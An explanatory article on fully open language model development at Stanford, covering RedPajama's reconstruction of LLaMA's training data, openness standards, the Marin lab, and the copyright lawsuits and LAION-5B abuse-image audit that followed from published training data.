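# Fully open language model development at Stanford, from RedPajama to Marin

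## What can be open in a language model, and who built these projects

A fully open language model is one whose developers publish the training data and training code along with the finished model. Few developers do this. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but keep the models on their own servers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others let anyone download a finished model but don't release the text it was trained on. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford University have helped build several projects that publish nearly everything: RedPajama, a family of training datasets; Levanter, a program for training models; and Marin, a laboratory that trains its models in public. Dial reported in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) that Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), finished the first and longest stage of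 its training on 5 November 2026.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights. Developers go through much the same stages whether or not they publish anything, and each stage produces files that they can release or keep private.

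Developers gather most of their text from crawls of the public web and add computer code and scientific papers. They then discard a good deal of it, such as duplicates, spam and pages that score badly on an automatic test of quality. They split the rest into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and decide how much of each source to use in training. According to Marin's retrospective on its 32B model (32 billion parameters), the main mixture is about 97% Nemotron-CC, a collection of filtered and partly machine-rewritten web text from the chip company Nvidia, with 2.3% program code and 0.5% mathematical text. A developer can publish the raw text, the filtered text, the filtering code or the list of proportions without publishing the others. The filtering code matters because two teams that start from the same crawl and filter it differently end up with different datasets.

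Next comes pretraining. The model reads the tokens in batches and tries to predict each one from those before it. The loss is its average error. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. After each batch, an algorithm called the optimizer works out which way to nudge every weight so that the loss falls. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge: too large and training can become unstable, too small and it wastes computation. Marin 32B read about 33 million tokens per step and took 192,000 steps, or 6.4 trillion tokens in all. Researchers count the cost in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb allows six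 FLOPs per parameter per token. For Marin 32B that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

After pretraining, developers have more than the final weights. They have the training code with all its settings, the order of the data, which shows what the model had read by a given moment, and logs of the loss and other measurements. They also have checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and records of failed runs. Developers rarely have a reason to publish the failed runs, though another team about to make the same mistake would probably learn more from them than from the successful run.

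Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually lower the learning rate step by step and mix in better data, a phase called the cooldown. In Marin 32B, it took up the last sixth of the steps, and about 30% of the text came from hand-picked sources such as scientific papers, mathematics and question-and-answer sites. The cooldown has its own data mixture, which developers can publish or withhold. They can also publish a checkpoint from just before the cooldown, which lets another group try a different one without repeating the first five sixths of the run.

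Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) uses the term for everything developers do to a model after pretraining. This usually includes training on example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The artifacts of post-training, which are scarce, are the conversations, the tasks and the programs that grade the attempts. Feuer writes that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other young AI companies buy closed datasets from brokers instead. An assistant can therefore be much less open than its base model, even when the base model is fully open.

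Opening up evaluation, the last stage, takes more than publishing scores. Nearly every developer reports scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a score depends on the exact prompts and the scoring code. Marin warns that its own numbers may differ from those that other testing programs give for the same models. A score also means little if the test questions were in the training data, a fault known as contamination. Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist behind Marin, told Air Street Press in late 2024 that he and his co-authors had looked at 30 major language models, and that only 9 came with enough information to tell whether their scores reflected training on the test. Readers therefore need to know about the training data as well as the evaluation code to judge a score.

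### Degrees of openness

Marin uses "open weights" for a model whose weights anyone can download without a restrictive licence, even if its developers don't disclose how they made it. It uses "open source" for a model whose weights, training code and training data are all public on the same terms. Others use "open source" more loosely, so "fully open" is clearer. By these definitions, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 have only open weights, while Marin and OLMo, a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are fully open. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) places Nvidia's Nemotron models between the two categories because Nvidia released much, but not all, of their data.

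Open weights give a researcher much more than paid access over the internet. She can run the model on her own machines, inspect the numbers inside it as it works, and train it further. The company cannot withdraw or silently alter her copy. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), dismisses this as "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). That is a little harsh, since Liang, who strongly favors full openness, told Air Street Press that the weights of Meta's Llama models had led to safety research that might not otherwise have happened.

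A researcher who has only a model's weights cannot find out why the model came to behave as it does. With the training data, she can search for a test question or for the source of a passage that the model repeats word for word. With the training code as well, she can change one ingredient, train again and compare the two models, which is the usual way to show that one thing caused another. Checkpoints let her find roughly when a behaviour appeared and, if the data order is also public, what data the model had just been trained on. Retraining is expensive, and hardly any university could supply the 10²⁴ FLOPs needed to repeat Marin 32B with one change, so researchers usually retrain much smaller models or restart from a late checkpoint.

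The argument for knowing a model's training data gets stronger as more people build on the same few models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where about 200 of some two million models account for nearly half of all downloads. If the developers of those 200 left something out of their training data or included something harmful, everyone who builds on their models inherits that choice, and few can see it.

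In open development, the work is public before there is a finished model to release. Marin, which calls itself an "open lab", shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time and invites outsiders to take part. They can read a forecast before the result is in and later check that nobody adjusted it. They can also count the failed experiments, whereas a published paper might mention only the one that worked, and raise objections early enough to change the model. A developer who publishes everything on the day of release can include the full record of failures, if it kept one, but by then it is too late for outsiders to influence how that model is built.

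Several organisations have tried to turn such distinctions into standards. The most detailed is the Model Openness Framework of LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, which supports open source software. It grew out of a paper, *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which argued that the lack of a common standard made it hard to verify developers' claims or build on their work. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) names 17 components of a model's development and sorts releases into three classes, with each higher class including everything in the one below it.

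| Class | What developers must release | What others can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, short descriptions of the model and its data | Use, change and redistribute the model; fine-tune it; build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and supporting tools | Understand the training process; check benchmark claims |
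| I, Open Science Model | Also a research paper, the datasets, the data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints and log files | Audit the whole process; build a similar model; experiment with the data |

Stanford HAI adopted Class I as its standard in August 2026. Landay argues that anything less rules out whole lines of research, such as how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions or how fairly a model represents different groups of people. He also includes testing new architectures at large scale, though a shortage of computing power is likely to limit that work long before a shortage of published files does.

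HAI's wording on training data is looser than the standard it cites. HAI accepts either the data or "a thoroughly documented, auditable account of it", whereas LF AI & Data require the datasets themselves, under any licence, or at least links to the raw data and the code that processed it. HAI also wants outsiders to have a real way to contribute, which goes beyond the standard. The framework's 17 components do not include failed runs, plans or forecasts. A developer could therefore reach the top class while publishing only what worked, so open development needs a separate name.

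The best-known definition of open source AI, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), is less strict about data. OSI is the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open source software. Version 1.0 of its AI definition, which is still current, requires the weights and the complete code for processing data and training. For the data, it requires only information detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the data they used and say where to find any that is public or for sale. They do not have to release data that they cannot lawfully share.

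OSI defends the exception in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Hospitals can't publish patient records, and the law often lets a developer train on a text without letting it redistribute the text. OSI argues that if the definition required every document, open source AI would shrink to a small niche of models trained on freely shareable data. OSI also denies that training data is the equivalent of source code, because people who modify a finished model don't necessarily go back to the data. That seems right about modification, but it is much less convincing about study, because a description of a dataset is a poor substitute for the data. Researchers can't search a description for a leaked test question, for example, and OSI itself concedes that training data is important for studying these systems. The stricter standard is therefore the relevant one for safety research and reproducibility.

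Few prominent developers meet even the lower standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks for. OSI may revise its definition, which dates from October 2024. In June 2026 it announced a two-year research post whose planned work included exploring possible revisions (*Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*).

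### Earlier efforts, and the people behind the Stanford projects

Other projects worked this way before Stanford's researchers did. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Marin, lists BLOOM, Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 as projects that had already opened some combination of data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. BigScience, a large international collaboration, developed BLOOM, and the research group EleutherAI developed Pythia. According to OSI's FAQ, Pythia, OLMo and LLM360's Amber passed when volunteers tried out OSI's definition, and BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence.

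At Stanford, the work began in the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which HAI launched in August 2021 with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. Developers train a foundation model, such as a language model, on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. In *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), Stanford HAI complained that industry held most of the computing power and engineering skill, and that developers often did not release the data and code needed to reproduce a model. The center promised open tools for training and evaluation.

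Liang has directed CRFM from the start. He also co-founded Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI and hosts open models for paying customers. He co-founded a second company, Simile AI, according to the notice for his 2026 conference talk *Marin*. Together AI led the RedPajama project, with CRFM and Stanford's Hazy Research group among its partners. Hazy Research is the machine learning laboratory of Christopher Ré, another Together AI co-founder.

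David Hall did much of the engineering. According to The Org's directory entry *David Hall*, he co-founded Semantic Machines, a conversational AI company that Microsoft bought, and then helped create Levanter and Marin at CRFM. In his *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Hall recalls that he and Liang started Marin in 2024 and that it had one full-time employee for a long time. In 2025, Marin joined Open Athena and grew to ten.

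Open Athena is a nonprofit that operates in the United States and Britain. It supplies university laboratories with engineers and computing power, and Marin is its most significant project, according to *techsocials 2607*, the notice of a talk by its chief executive, Jeff Hammerbacher. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena says its purpose is to keep AI open to academic research, and thanks the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation for the computing power behind Marin's largest model. That model trained on chips from Nvidia, which Jen-Hsun Huang runs. Google, which designs rival chips, donated the computing power for Marin's earlier models.

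Much of the case for full openness comes from people with a stake in it. Together AI needs good models that it can host without asking permission, and chip makers gain when more people train models. Landay, whose institute houses CRFM, concludes that universities are the right institutions to build open models. These interests are a reason to look at what the projects did as well as what their founders say about them, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

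Liang holds that openness is essential for safety. But any company or government with enough chips can learn how to build a strong model from the same files that let a researcher trace a bad behaviour to its source. This raises the question of whether the openness serves safety research and reproducibility or mainly spreads the ability to build such models.

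## RedPajama: rebuilding the training data of LLaMA

RedPajama began in April 2023 as an attempt to rebuild the training data of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta had published two months earlier. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reported that Meta had trained the models only on publicly available text, and that the 13B model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. The paper listed seven data sources and the share of each. But Meta did not release the text it had gathered and filtered, and it licensed the models for non-commercial research only.

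Together AI wanted a version of LLaMA that companies could use and that researchers could inspect, including its training data. It planned to publish the dataset first, then base models, then models tuned to follow instructions. LLaMA was a good target because researchers could get its weights and compare the new models with it. The smallest size, 7B, mattered most because a model of that size runs on many consumer graphics cards.

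Together AI's partners at launch were Stanford's CRFM and Hazy Research, the company Ontocord.ai, and the DS3Lab at ETH Zurich. Together AI also thanked the Université de Montréal and LAION, a nonprofit that builds open datasets. *What's in the RedPajama-Data-1T LLM training set* (2023), by the developer Simon Willison, also lists the Quebec AI institute Mila.

The Stanford groups' exact part in RedPajama is hard to establish, though it is clearer for the tools than for the data. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) does not credit its authors by task, and the three of its 19 authors who list Stanford as an affiliation (Daniel Fu, Percy Liang and Christopher Ré) also list Together AI. Stanford's CRFM had built HELM, the set of benchmarks the team used to track its models during training. *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (Together AI, 2023) credits FlashAttention,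 a faster way to perform one of the most computationally demanding steps in a language model, jointly to Stanford and Together AI.

### The seven sources

Touvron and colleagues put their dataset at roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, but RedPajama's developers aimed for about 1.25 trillion. The difference is mostly repetition. Meta's larger models read Wikipedia and the books more than twice and got through only 64% of the code. To find the number of distinct tokens in a source, one takes its share of the 1.4 trillion and divides by the number of passes. For Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that is 0.67 × 1.4 trillion / 1.10, or about 853 billion. The same sum over all seven sources gives 1.26 trillion. Together AI's own figures, in billions of tokens, are close to this:

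| Source | RedPajama-V1 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 878 | 852 |
| C4 | 175 | 190 |
| GitHub | 59 | 100 |
| Books | 26 | 25 |
| arXiv | 28 | 33 |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 25 |
| Stack Exchange | 20 | 27 |
| Total | 1,210 | 1,252 |

The totals agree partly because Together AI tuned its filters to match Meta's counts. The table is therefore weak evidence that the two datasets contain similar text.

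**Common Crawl** supplied almost three quarters of the tokens and accounted for most of the guesswork. Meta used five snapshots of the archive from 2017 to 2020 but did not name them. The RedPajama team took one from each year from 2019 to 2023, so at least three of its five cannot be Meta's. Like Meta, the team ran the pages through CCNet, an open program that removes duplicates and sorts pages by language. CCNet also scores each page with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. The score is the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, and is higher for pages that read less like Wikipedia. CCNet uses it to sort pages into "head", "middle" and "tail", and the team discarded the tail, which has the highest perplexity.

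Meta had then applied a second filter, a classifier that picked out pages resembling those that Wikipedia articles cite as references. Meta published neither the classifier nor the cutoff. Weber and colleagues extracted 38 million links from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages, and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. They discarded every page that scored below 0.25, a cutoff they chose only because it left about as much text as Meta had.

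**C4** was the easy one because the team could download it as a finished public dataset. It also comes from Common Crawl. Meta's researchers had included it because mixing differently cleaned versions of the web improved their models in early experiments.

For **GitHub**, both teams took code from a public Google collection and kept projects under three permissive licences. Meta said it removed low-quality files based on line length and the proportion of letters and digits but didn't give the limits, so the RedPajama team set its own. It dropped files with any line over 1,000 characters, an average line length over 100, or less than 25% letters and digits, as well as files whose extension was not on a list. These rules left 41% less code than Meta had. The shortfall probably mattered less than its size suggests, because LLaMA's 7B model read only about 45 billion tokens of code.

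The team had to devise less of its own method for the remaining sources. It used a **Wikipedia** copy from March 2023, whereas Meta's was from the summer of 2022. It downloaded the source files of **arXiv** papers and removed preambles, comments and bibliographies. From **Stack Exchange**, a network of question-and-answer sites, it kept the 28 largest sites and sorted the answers by score. The **books** came from Project Gutenberg, whose texts are out of copyright, and from Books3. The team later withdrew Books3 over copyright, which also led to lawsuits against AI developers.

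Later papers identified other gaps in Meta's description. *Dolma* (2024), which documents a later open dataset, notes that Meta reported no extra language filtering for C4, code, books, scientific papers or Stack Exchange. Meta's paper also names the algorithm used to train LLaMA's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but not the text it was trained on. The algorithm repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, so the resulting list of merges gives evidence about that text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used the list to estimate that books made up 23.1% of the text, compared with 4.5% of the model's training data. The researchers suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate mixture.

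### Training models on the copy

The team then trained models on the new dataset and compared them with LLaMA. It named the models RedPajama-INCITE, after the US government programme that provided the computing. The Université de Montréal, LAION and EleutherAI had won a grant from the programme in autumn 2022 for time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The team trained the 7B model on 3,072 Nvidia V100 chips and the 3B model on 1,536.

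Summit was not well suited to the job. Its IBM processors use an unusual instruction set, and recent versions of PyTorch, the standard training software, were not available prebuilt for them, so the team had to compile PyTorch from scratch and assemble its own training software. Slow connections between machines limited how many chips could usefully work on one model. Adding more would have required larger batches, which would have hurt the training.

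The worst problem was probably the number format. Most developers train in bf16, a 16-bit format that can represent very large and very small numbers. V100 chips don't support it, so the team used fp16, which has a much narrower range. The tiny corrections that training computes for each weight can round to zero in fp16. To prevent this, the team multiplied the loss by a large factor before computing the corrections and divided the factor out afterwards. The team still had to use a lower learning rate for the 7B model than Meta had, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴.

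The team also deliberately used the architecture of Pythia, EleutherAI's fully open model family, instead of LLaMA's, so that it could compare RedPajama with the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) reported that RedPajama had come out ahead, with a HELM average of 0.416 against 0.400 for Pythia-7B. But Pythia was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the two models were about equal when the RedPajama model had been trained on the same number. That comparison slightly disadvantaged RedPajama, because its learning rate was still high and models usually improve as it falls. The results suggest that RedPajama, which was much larger than the Pile, was at least as good, a weaker claim than Together AI made.

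The finished 3B model, trained on 800 billion tokens, was the best open model of its size on these tests. It averaged 0.406 on HELM, ahead of Pythia-2.8B (0.377) and GPT-Neo (0.357), which were both trained on far less text. The 7B base model was trained on a trillion tokens, the same number as LLaMA-7B, but scored 0.431 to LLaMA's 0.472. It was also slightly behind two other open-weight models of the time, MPT-7B (0.444) and Falcon-7B (0.441).

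An instruction-tuned version scored 0.492 and beat them all, though LLaMA was not instruction-tuned. To limit contamination, the developers removed 137 of 1,069 tasks from the tuning data because of overlap with HELM's questions, according to Together AI's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023).

Weber and colleagues write that the base model lagged only on tasks that compare the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers. Their scores don't fully support this for LLaMA. The four tasks of that kind account for about 60% of the gap, but the model also trailed LLaMA on ten of the other twelve. The paper gives two likely causes, training in fp16 with a low learning rate and the differences between their dataset and Meta's. The Pythia architecture could be a third.

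Better evidence on the cause came from OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*, in which Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu of Berkeley trained their own models on RedPajama. They used LLaMA's architecture, learning rate and other settings, and ran the training on Google's TPU chips. Their 7B model averaged 0.55 on a set of standard tests, against 0.53 for LLaMA. One of the scores looks wrong, because it puts LLaMA far behind on a test where a second scoring method puts the two level. Without that score, both models average 0.54. If the data had been the main reason for the INCITE model's weakness, OpenLLaMA should have been weak too.

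The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenLLaMA changed the chips, architecture and settings together, and Geng and Liu did not run HELM. On the tests they used, the INCITE paper reports an average of 0.688 for both its 7B model and LLaMA, probably because of an error in LLaMA's score. The paper gives LLaMA's accuracy on the ARC-easy test as 0.525, but Geng and Liu measured 0.68 for accuracy and 0.52 by another scoring method. Using 0.68 would raise LLaMA's average to about 0.71.

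Meta's published description was detailed enough for others to train a model about as strong as LLaMA, given suitable hardware, but not to reproduce its dataset. Nobody outside Meta can measure how far RedPajama differs from the original, so researchers can't safely use it to explain why LLaMA gives a particular answer. They can use it to explain OpenLLaMA's answers. When OpenLLaMA did unusually well on two tests, Geng and Liu suspected contamination and dropped both from the comparison, and others could check RedPajama for the test material.

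### Raw text in place of a finished dataset

In June 2023 Together AI planned a second dataset like the first, with two to three trillion tokens, more code and a better mixture. In October it instead released a collection of only web text in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken from 84 Common Crawl snapshots (Together AI, *RedPajama-Data-v2*, 2023). The collection contains 113 billion documents, which Weber and colleagues later estimated at about 124 trillion tokens. The developers again ran everything through CCNet but this time kept the tail.

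They also left most of the filtering to the user. For the head and middle, which hold about 51 trillion tokens, they published 46 measurements of each document, called quality signals. Some are simple statistics, such as the number of words or the fraction of lines that end in an ellipsis. Others measure repetition, count words from a list of obscenities, or estimate how closely a document resembles Wikipedia or books. Separate files identify exact duplicates, and removing those duplicates leaves about 30 trillion tokens.

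Researchers who download the first dataset get the pages that scored above 0.25 but cannot recover those that scored lower. With the second dataset, they can move the cutoff, train a small model on each version and find out whether it mattered. They will need a lot of storage, since Together AI's *FAQ* (2024) puts the whole collection at about 260 terabytes and a single snapshot at one to four. The tail, which holds more than half of the tokens, comes without quality signals, so anyone who wants to study what CCNet rejected has to compute them first.

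Together AI's example filter uses some of the rules that DeepMind devised for Gopher, a 2021 language model. It could be applied, for instance, to a recipe blog's index page with 600 words in 40 lines, where most lines are bullet points and many of the summaries are cut off with an ellipsis.

| Signal | Filter rejects the page if | Recipe page |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | below 50 or above 10,000 | 600 |
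| Average word length | below 3 or above 10 characters | 4.8 |
| "#" signs and ellipses per word | above 0.1 | 72 / 600 = 0.12 |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | above 0.9 | 30 / 40 = 0.75 |
| Share of characters in the commonest word pair | above 0.2 | 0.06 |

The page fails the filter because it has too many ellipses. A developer who wanted to keep such pages could raise the ellipsis limit to 0.15 and rerun the filter using the numbers already in the files.

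The example also shows why published code is more useful than a description of it. In Together AI's code, the comment on the bullet-point rule is that 90% of lines must start *without* a bullet, but the code rejects a page only when more than 90% of lines start *with* one. The recipe page passes the code's version of the rule and would fail the comment's. In a copy of the dataset's documentation on Hugging Face, the upper limit on words is 100,000, but the comment next to it still gives 10,000. A reader who had only the comments would build a different filter and have no way of noticing. The RedPajama team was in a similar position, because it had to work from Meta's written description.

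Weber and colleagues compared filters through ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, by training small models on the filtered text. Most of these models had 468 million parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. On text from one 2023 snapshot, a model trained without any filter averaged 36.4% across the benchmarks. Removing near-duplicates and applying the full Gopher rules raised this to 37.6%, the best result for any version of the dataset. Models trained on RefinedWeb, the filtered web text behind the Falcon models, averaged 37.9%, and those trained on the web portion of the first RedPajama dataset averaged 35.6%.

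The RedPajama paper concludes that different filters can lead to "wildly different model performance", but at this size the models trained on versions of the second dataset all scored between 35.3% and 37.6%. Models this small are close to guessing on some of the tests, so a gap of half a point may well be noise. The unfiltered model was better at predicting text from a wide range of sources, with a perplexity of 31.1 against 34.5 for the model with the best benchmark scores. Evidently, a filter that improves benchmark scores can also remove kinds of writing that the model would otherwise have learned to predict.

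At 1.6 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, the differences were larger. The full Gopher rules with a Wikipedia-reference classifier gave 50.0%, a looser set of Gopher rules with other filters gave 47.9%, and RefinedWeb gave 52.0%. The raw pool made filters easy to compare, but none of those tested beat the best ready-made dataset. The RedPajama team also did not thoroughly check the data for benchmark questions or personal information.

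### Who used RedPajama, and what replaced it

MPT and OpenLLaMA used the first dataset within weeks of its release. By October 2023, Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* reported more than 190,000 downloads of it and over 500 models using it. Weber and colleagues list Snowflake's Arctic, Salesforce's XGen, Apple's OpenELM and Ai2's OLMo among the models that used one of the two datasets. These are the project's own claims, and they don't show how much of each model's training text came from RedPajama.

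Developers also corrected the dataset, which they could not have done with Meta's. On the day of its release, Willison looked through the list of files and wondered whether the team had removed duplicates between the web snapshots. The chip company Cerebras later searched the whole dataset for duplicates. It reported in *SlimPajama* that it had cut 49.6% of the bytes, mostly by removing duplicates, which were most common in Common Crawl and GitHub. That left 627 billion tokens, so the original figure of 1.2 trillion tokens had overstated the amount of distinct text by nearly a factor of two. Cerebras published the cleaned version as SlimPajama, and other developers built on it.

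RedPajama's specialised parts seem to have stayed in use longer than its web text. Ai2 reused the arXiv and Stack Exchange portions in Dolma, the dataset for its OLMo models. A developer on Hugging Face repeated the OpenLLaMA experiment with RedPajama's Wikipedia, arXiv, books and Stack Exchange text, but took web pages from Falcon's dataset and code from another project.

Newer web datasets overtook both versions of RedPajama. By late 2024, DCLM-Pool offered 340 terabytes of raw web text, compared with 270 in the second RedPajama, and developers could also download web text that others had already filtered and tested. Stanford's later Marin project relied on these filtered datasets, training its first model mainly on the filtered part of DCLM and its 32B model mainly on Nemotron-CC.

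## What outsiders found in open training data

Many of the books in the first RedPajama dataset were pirated. They came from Books3, a collection of 196,640 titles that the developer Shawn Presser assembled in 2020 from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. EleutherAI put Books3 into the Pile. Meta took it from there for LLaMA and named it in its paper, so the RedPajama team used it as well. Together Computer's *RedPajama-Data* (2023), the notes that came with the code, lists Books3 among the datasets whose licences users should check.

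Hugging Face stopped hosting Books3 in October 2023 after complaints of infringement. The RedPajama team also withdrew its copy, though Weber and colleagues do not give the date. Anyone who downloads RedPajama today therefore gets less data than the INCITE and OpenLLaMA developers trained on and can't repeat their runs exactly.

It also came too late to stop the books from spreading, because Cerebras had already turned RedPajama into SlimPajama, which still contained the books. In December 2025 the author Elizabeth Lyon sued Adobe over SlimLM, a small model Adobe had trained on SlimPajama.

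### The lawsuits over RedPajama's books

In September 2023 *The Atlantic* published a searchable list of authors whose books were in Books3. A writer could search it for her name, then look for companies that had said they used Books3 or RedPajama.

MosaicML, which sold tools for training models, downloaded RedPajama in April 2023, the month it came out. It released MPT-7B in May and MPT-30B in June, along with a table of MPT-30B's training data that listed RedPajama's books. Databricks, a data-software company, bought MosaicML that July. A group of authors sued in March 2024. *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, by their lawyers at Saveri Law Firm, explains their reasoning that if MosaicML copied RedPajama's books, it must have copied Books3.

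The companies now admit the copying. According to Databricks' *Defendants’ Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026), MosaicML trained three MPT models on RedPajama's books and fine-tuned one of them to write stories, using fiction from Books3. Their defence is fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

The same case offers a rough comparison of the legal risks of disclosing training data and withholding it. The authors also sued over DBRX, a newer model whose training data Databricks has never publicly identified. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed that claim in August 2025 as "far too generalized", according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors’ Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025), while the claim over MPT went ahead. The authors then obtained evidence through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents,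 and tried again to bring the DBRX claim.

Breyer let the DBRX claim proceed eight months later, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026). The authors alleged that Databricks had copied their books while developing DBRX, though not that the books were in the final training data. Breyer held that this allegation was enough for now, and that Databricks might still win on the point. Secrecy about DBRX had delayed the claim, and the authors could probably not have revived it without the claim over MPT, an older model that Databricks' subsidiary had been open about, which kept the case alive and discovery open.

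Both sides have asked Breyer to decide the case without a trial. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026), which cites the court docket, gives 18 December 2026 as the new hearing date, with no trial date set. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), from a digital-rights nonprofit and a technology trade group, supports Databricks. The Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other publishers' groups oppose the company.

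The case against Salesforce is much less advanced. In Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), two authors argued that the "legally compliant" data Salesforce said it had used to train its XGen models consisted of RedPajama and the Pile. The court later merged their suit with a second one. Neither side had produced any documents by March 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2026). Salesforce denies infringement and pleads fair use. It wanted to seek a ruling without trial in August 2027, and the authors proposed to be ready for trial in June 2028.

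Apple's disclosure of training data for its minor models led to a lawsuit that also covered its main ones. In April 2024, Apple released OpenELM, a family of research models with at most 3 billion parameters, and named RedPajama as a source of training data. The writers Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025), they relied on that disclosure and on Hugging Face's description of RedPajama, which had mentioned Books3 until April 2024. They also accused Apple of using pirated books for Apple Intelligence, the AI system built into its phones and computers.

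In its answer to the complaint, Apple (2026) admitted that it had trained OpenELM on RedPajama's books, pleaded fair use, and stressed that OpenELM is a non-commercial model outside Apple Intelligence. It also admitted that the data for some of its other models contained books, but did not say which datasets they came from. The case is still open, and two trade publications reported in December that the authors now also accuse Apple of scanning printed books for training (The Publisher, *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say*, 2026; Entangled Text, *Apple scanned print books for its AI*, 2026). Apple has asked the court to keep the number of scans secret.

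All three suits target companies that trained on RedPajama. None of them names Together AI or Stanford, which published it.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Outsiders found a much worse kind of harm in LAION-5B. LAION released the dataset in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion web links to pictures, with their captions. Developers download the pictures themselves and train image generators on them. The developers of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open-weight image generator of the time, used parts of the dataset.

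In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied abuse of the internet, published an audit titled *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess, so Thiel could not download the pictures to inspect them. He chose which links to check using the automatic safety score LAION had published for each picture. He sent those links to a service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Child-protection specialists then verified matches.

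Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Roughly one entry in 1.8 million was suspected, so a developer looking at random samples would almost certainly miss them. Thiel pointed out that the true number was higher, because many links had stopped working and fingerprints mainly detect images the authorities already know about.

LAION took the dataset offline the same week, along with an earlier one, LAION-400M. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, including all 1,008 that the audit had confirmed. People who still had the old version could compare it with the new one and delete anything missing from the new one. They could not remove the images' influence from a model they had already trained, and copies of the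 older Stable Diffusion models stayed in circulation.

Thiel could not have done this audit from a model's weights alone, because nobody can recover a list of training images from them. Google trained its first Imagen model on LAION-400M and a private collection of about the same size, so outsiders could check only the LAION half. There's no reason to assume the private half was cleaner, since any large collection from the web is likely to have similar problems unless someone screens it carefully.

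LAION's openness also led to a lawsuit. The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in its data and sued the nonprofit. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under an exception for scientific research, but the small nonprofit still had to defend a list that a company would have kept private.

### How much secrecy protects a developer

Publishing training data may invite lawsuits, but withholding it does not necessarily prevent them. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023 (Justin Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026), six months before authors sued MosaicML, although OpenAI had published far less about its data. The parties in the OpenAI case have asked for a ruling on fair use, which was still pending in November 2026.

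Anthropic's case seems at first to show that keeping training data secret can delay a lawsuit by years. Willison's *Anthropic wins a major fair use victory for AI* quotes the judge's finding that co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing it was pirated. Authors sued in August 2024, according to PYMNTS, about three and a half years later. MosaicML faced its first suit only eleven months after its download.

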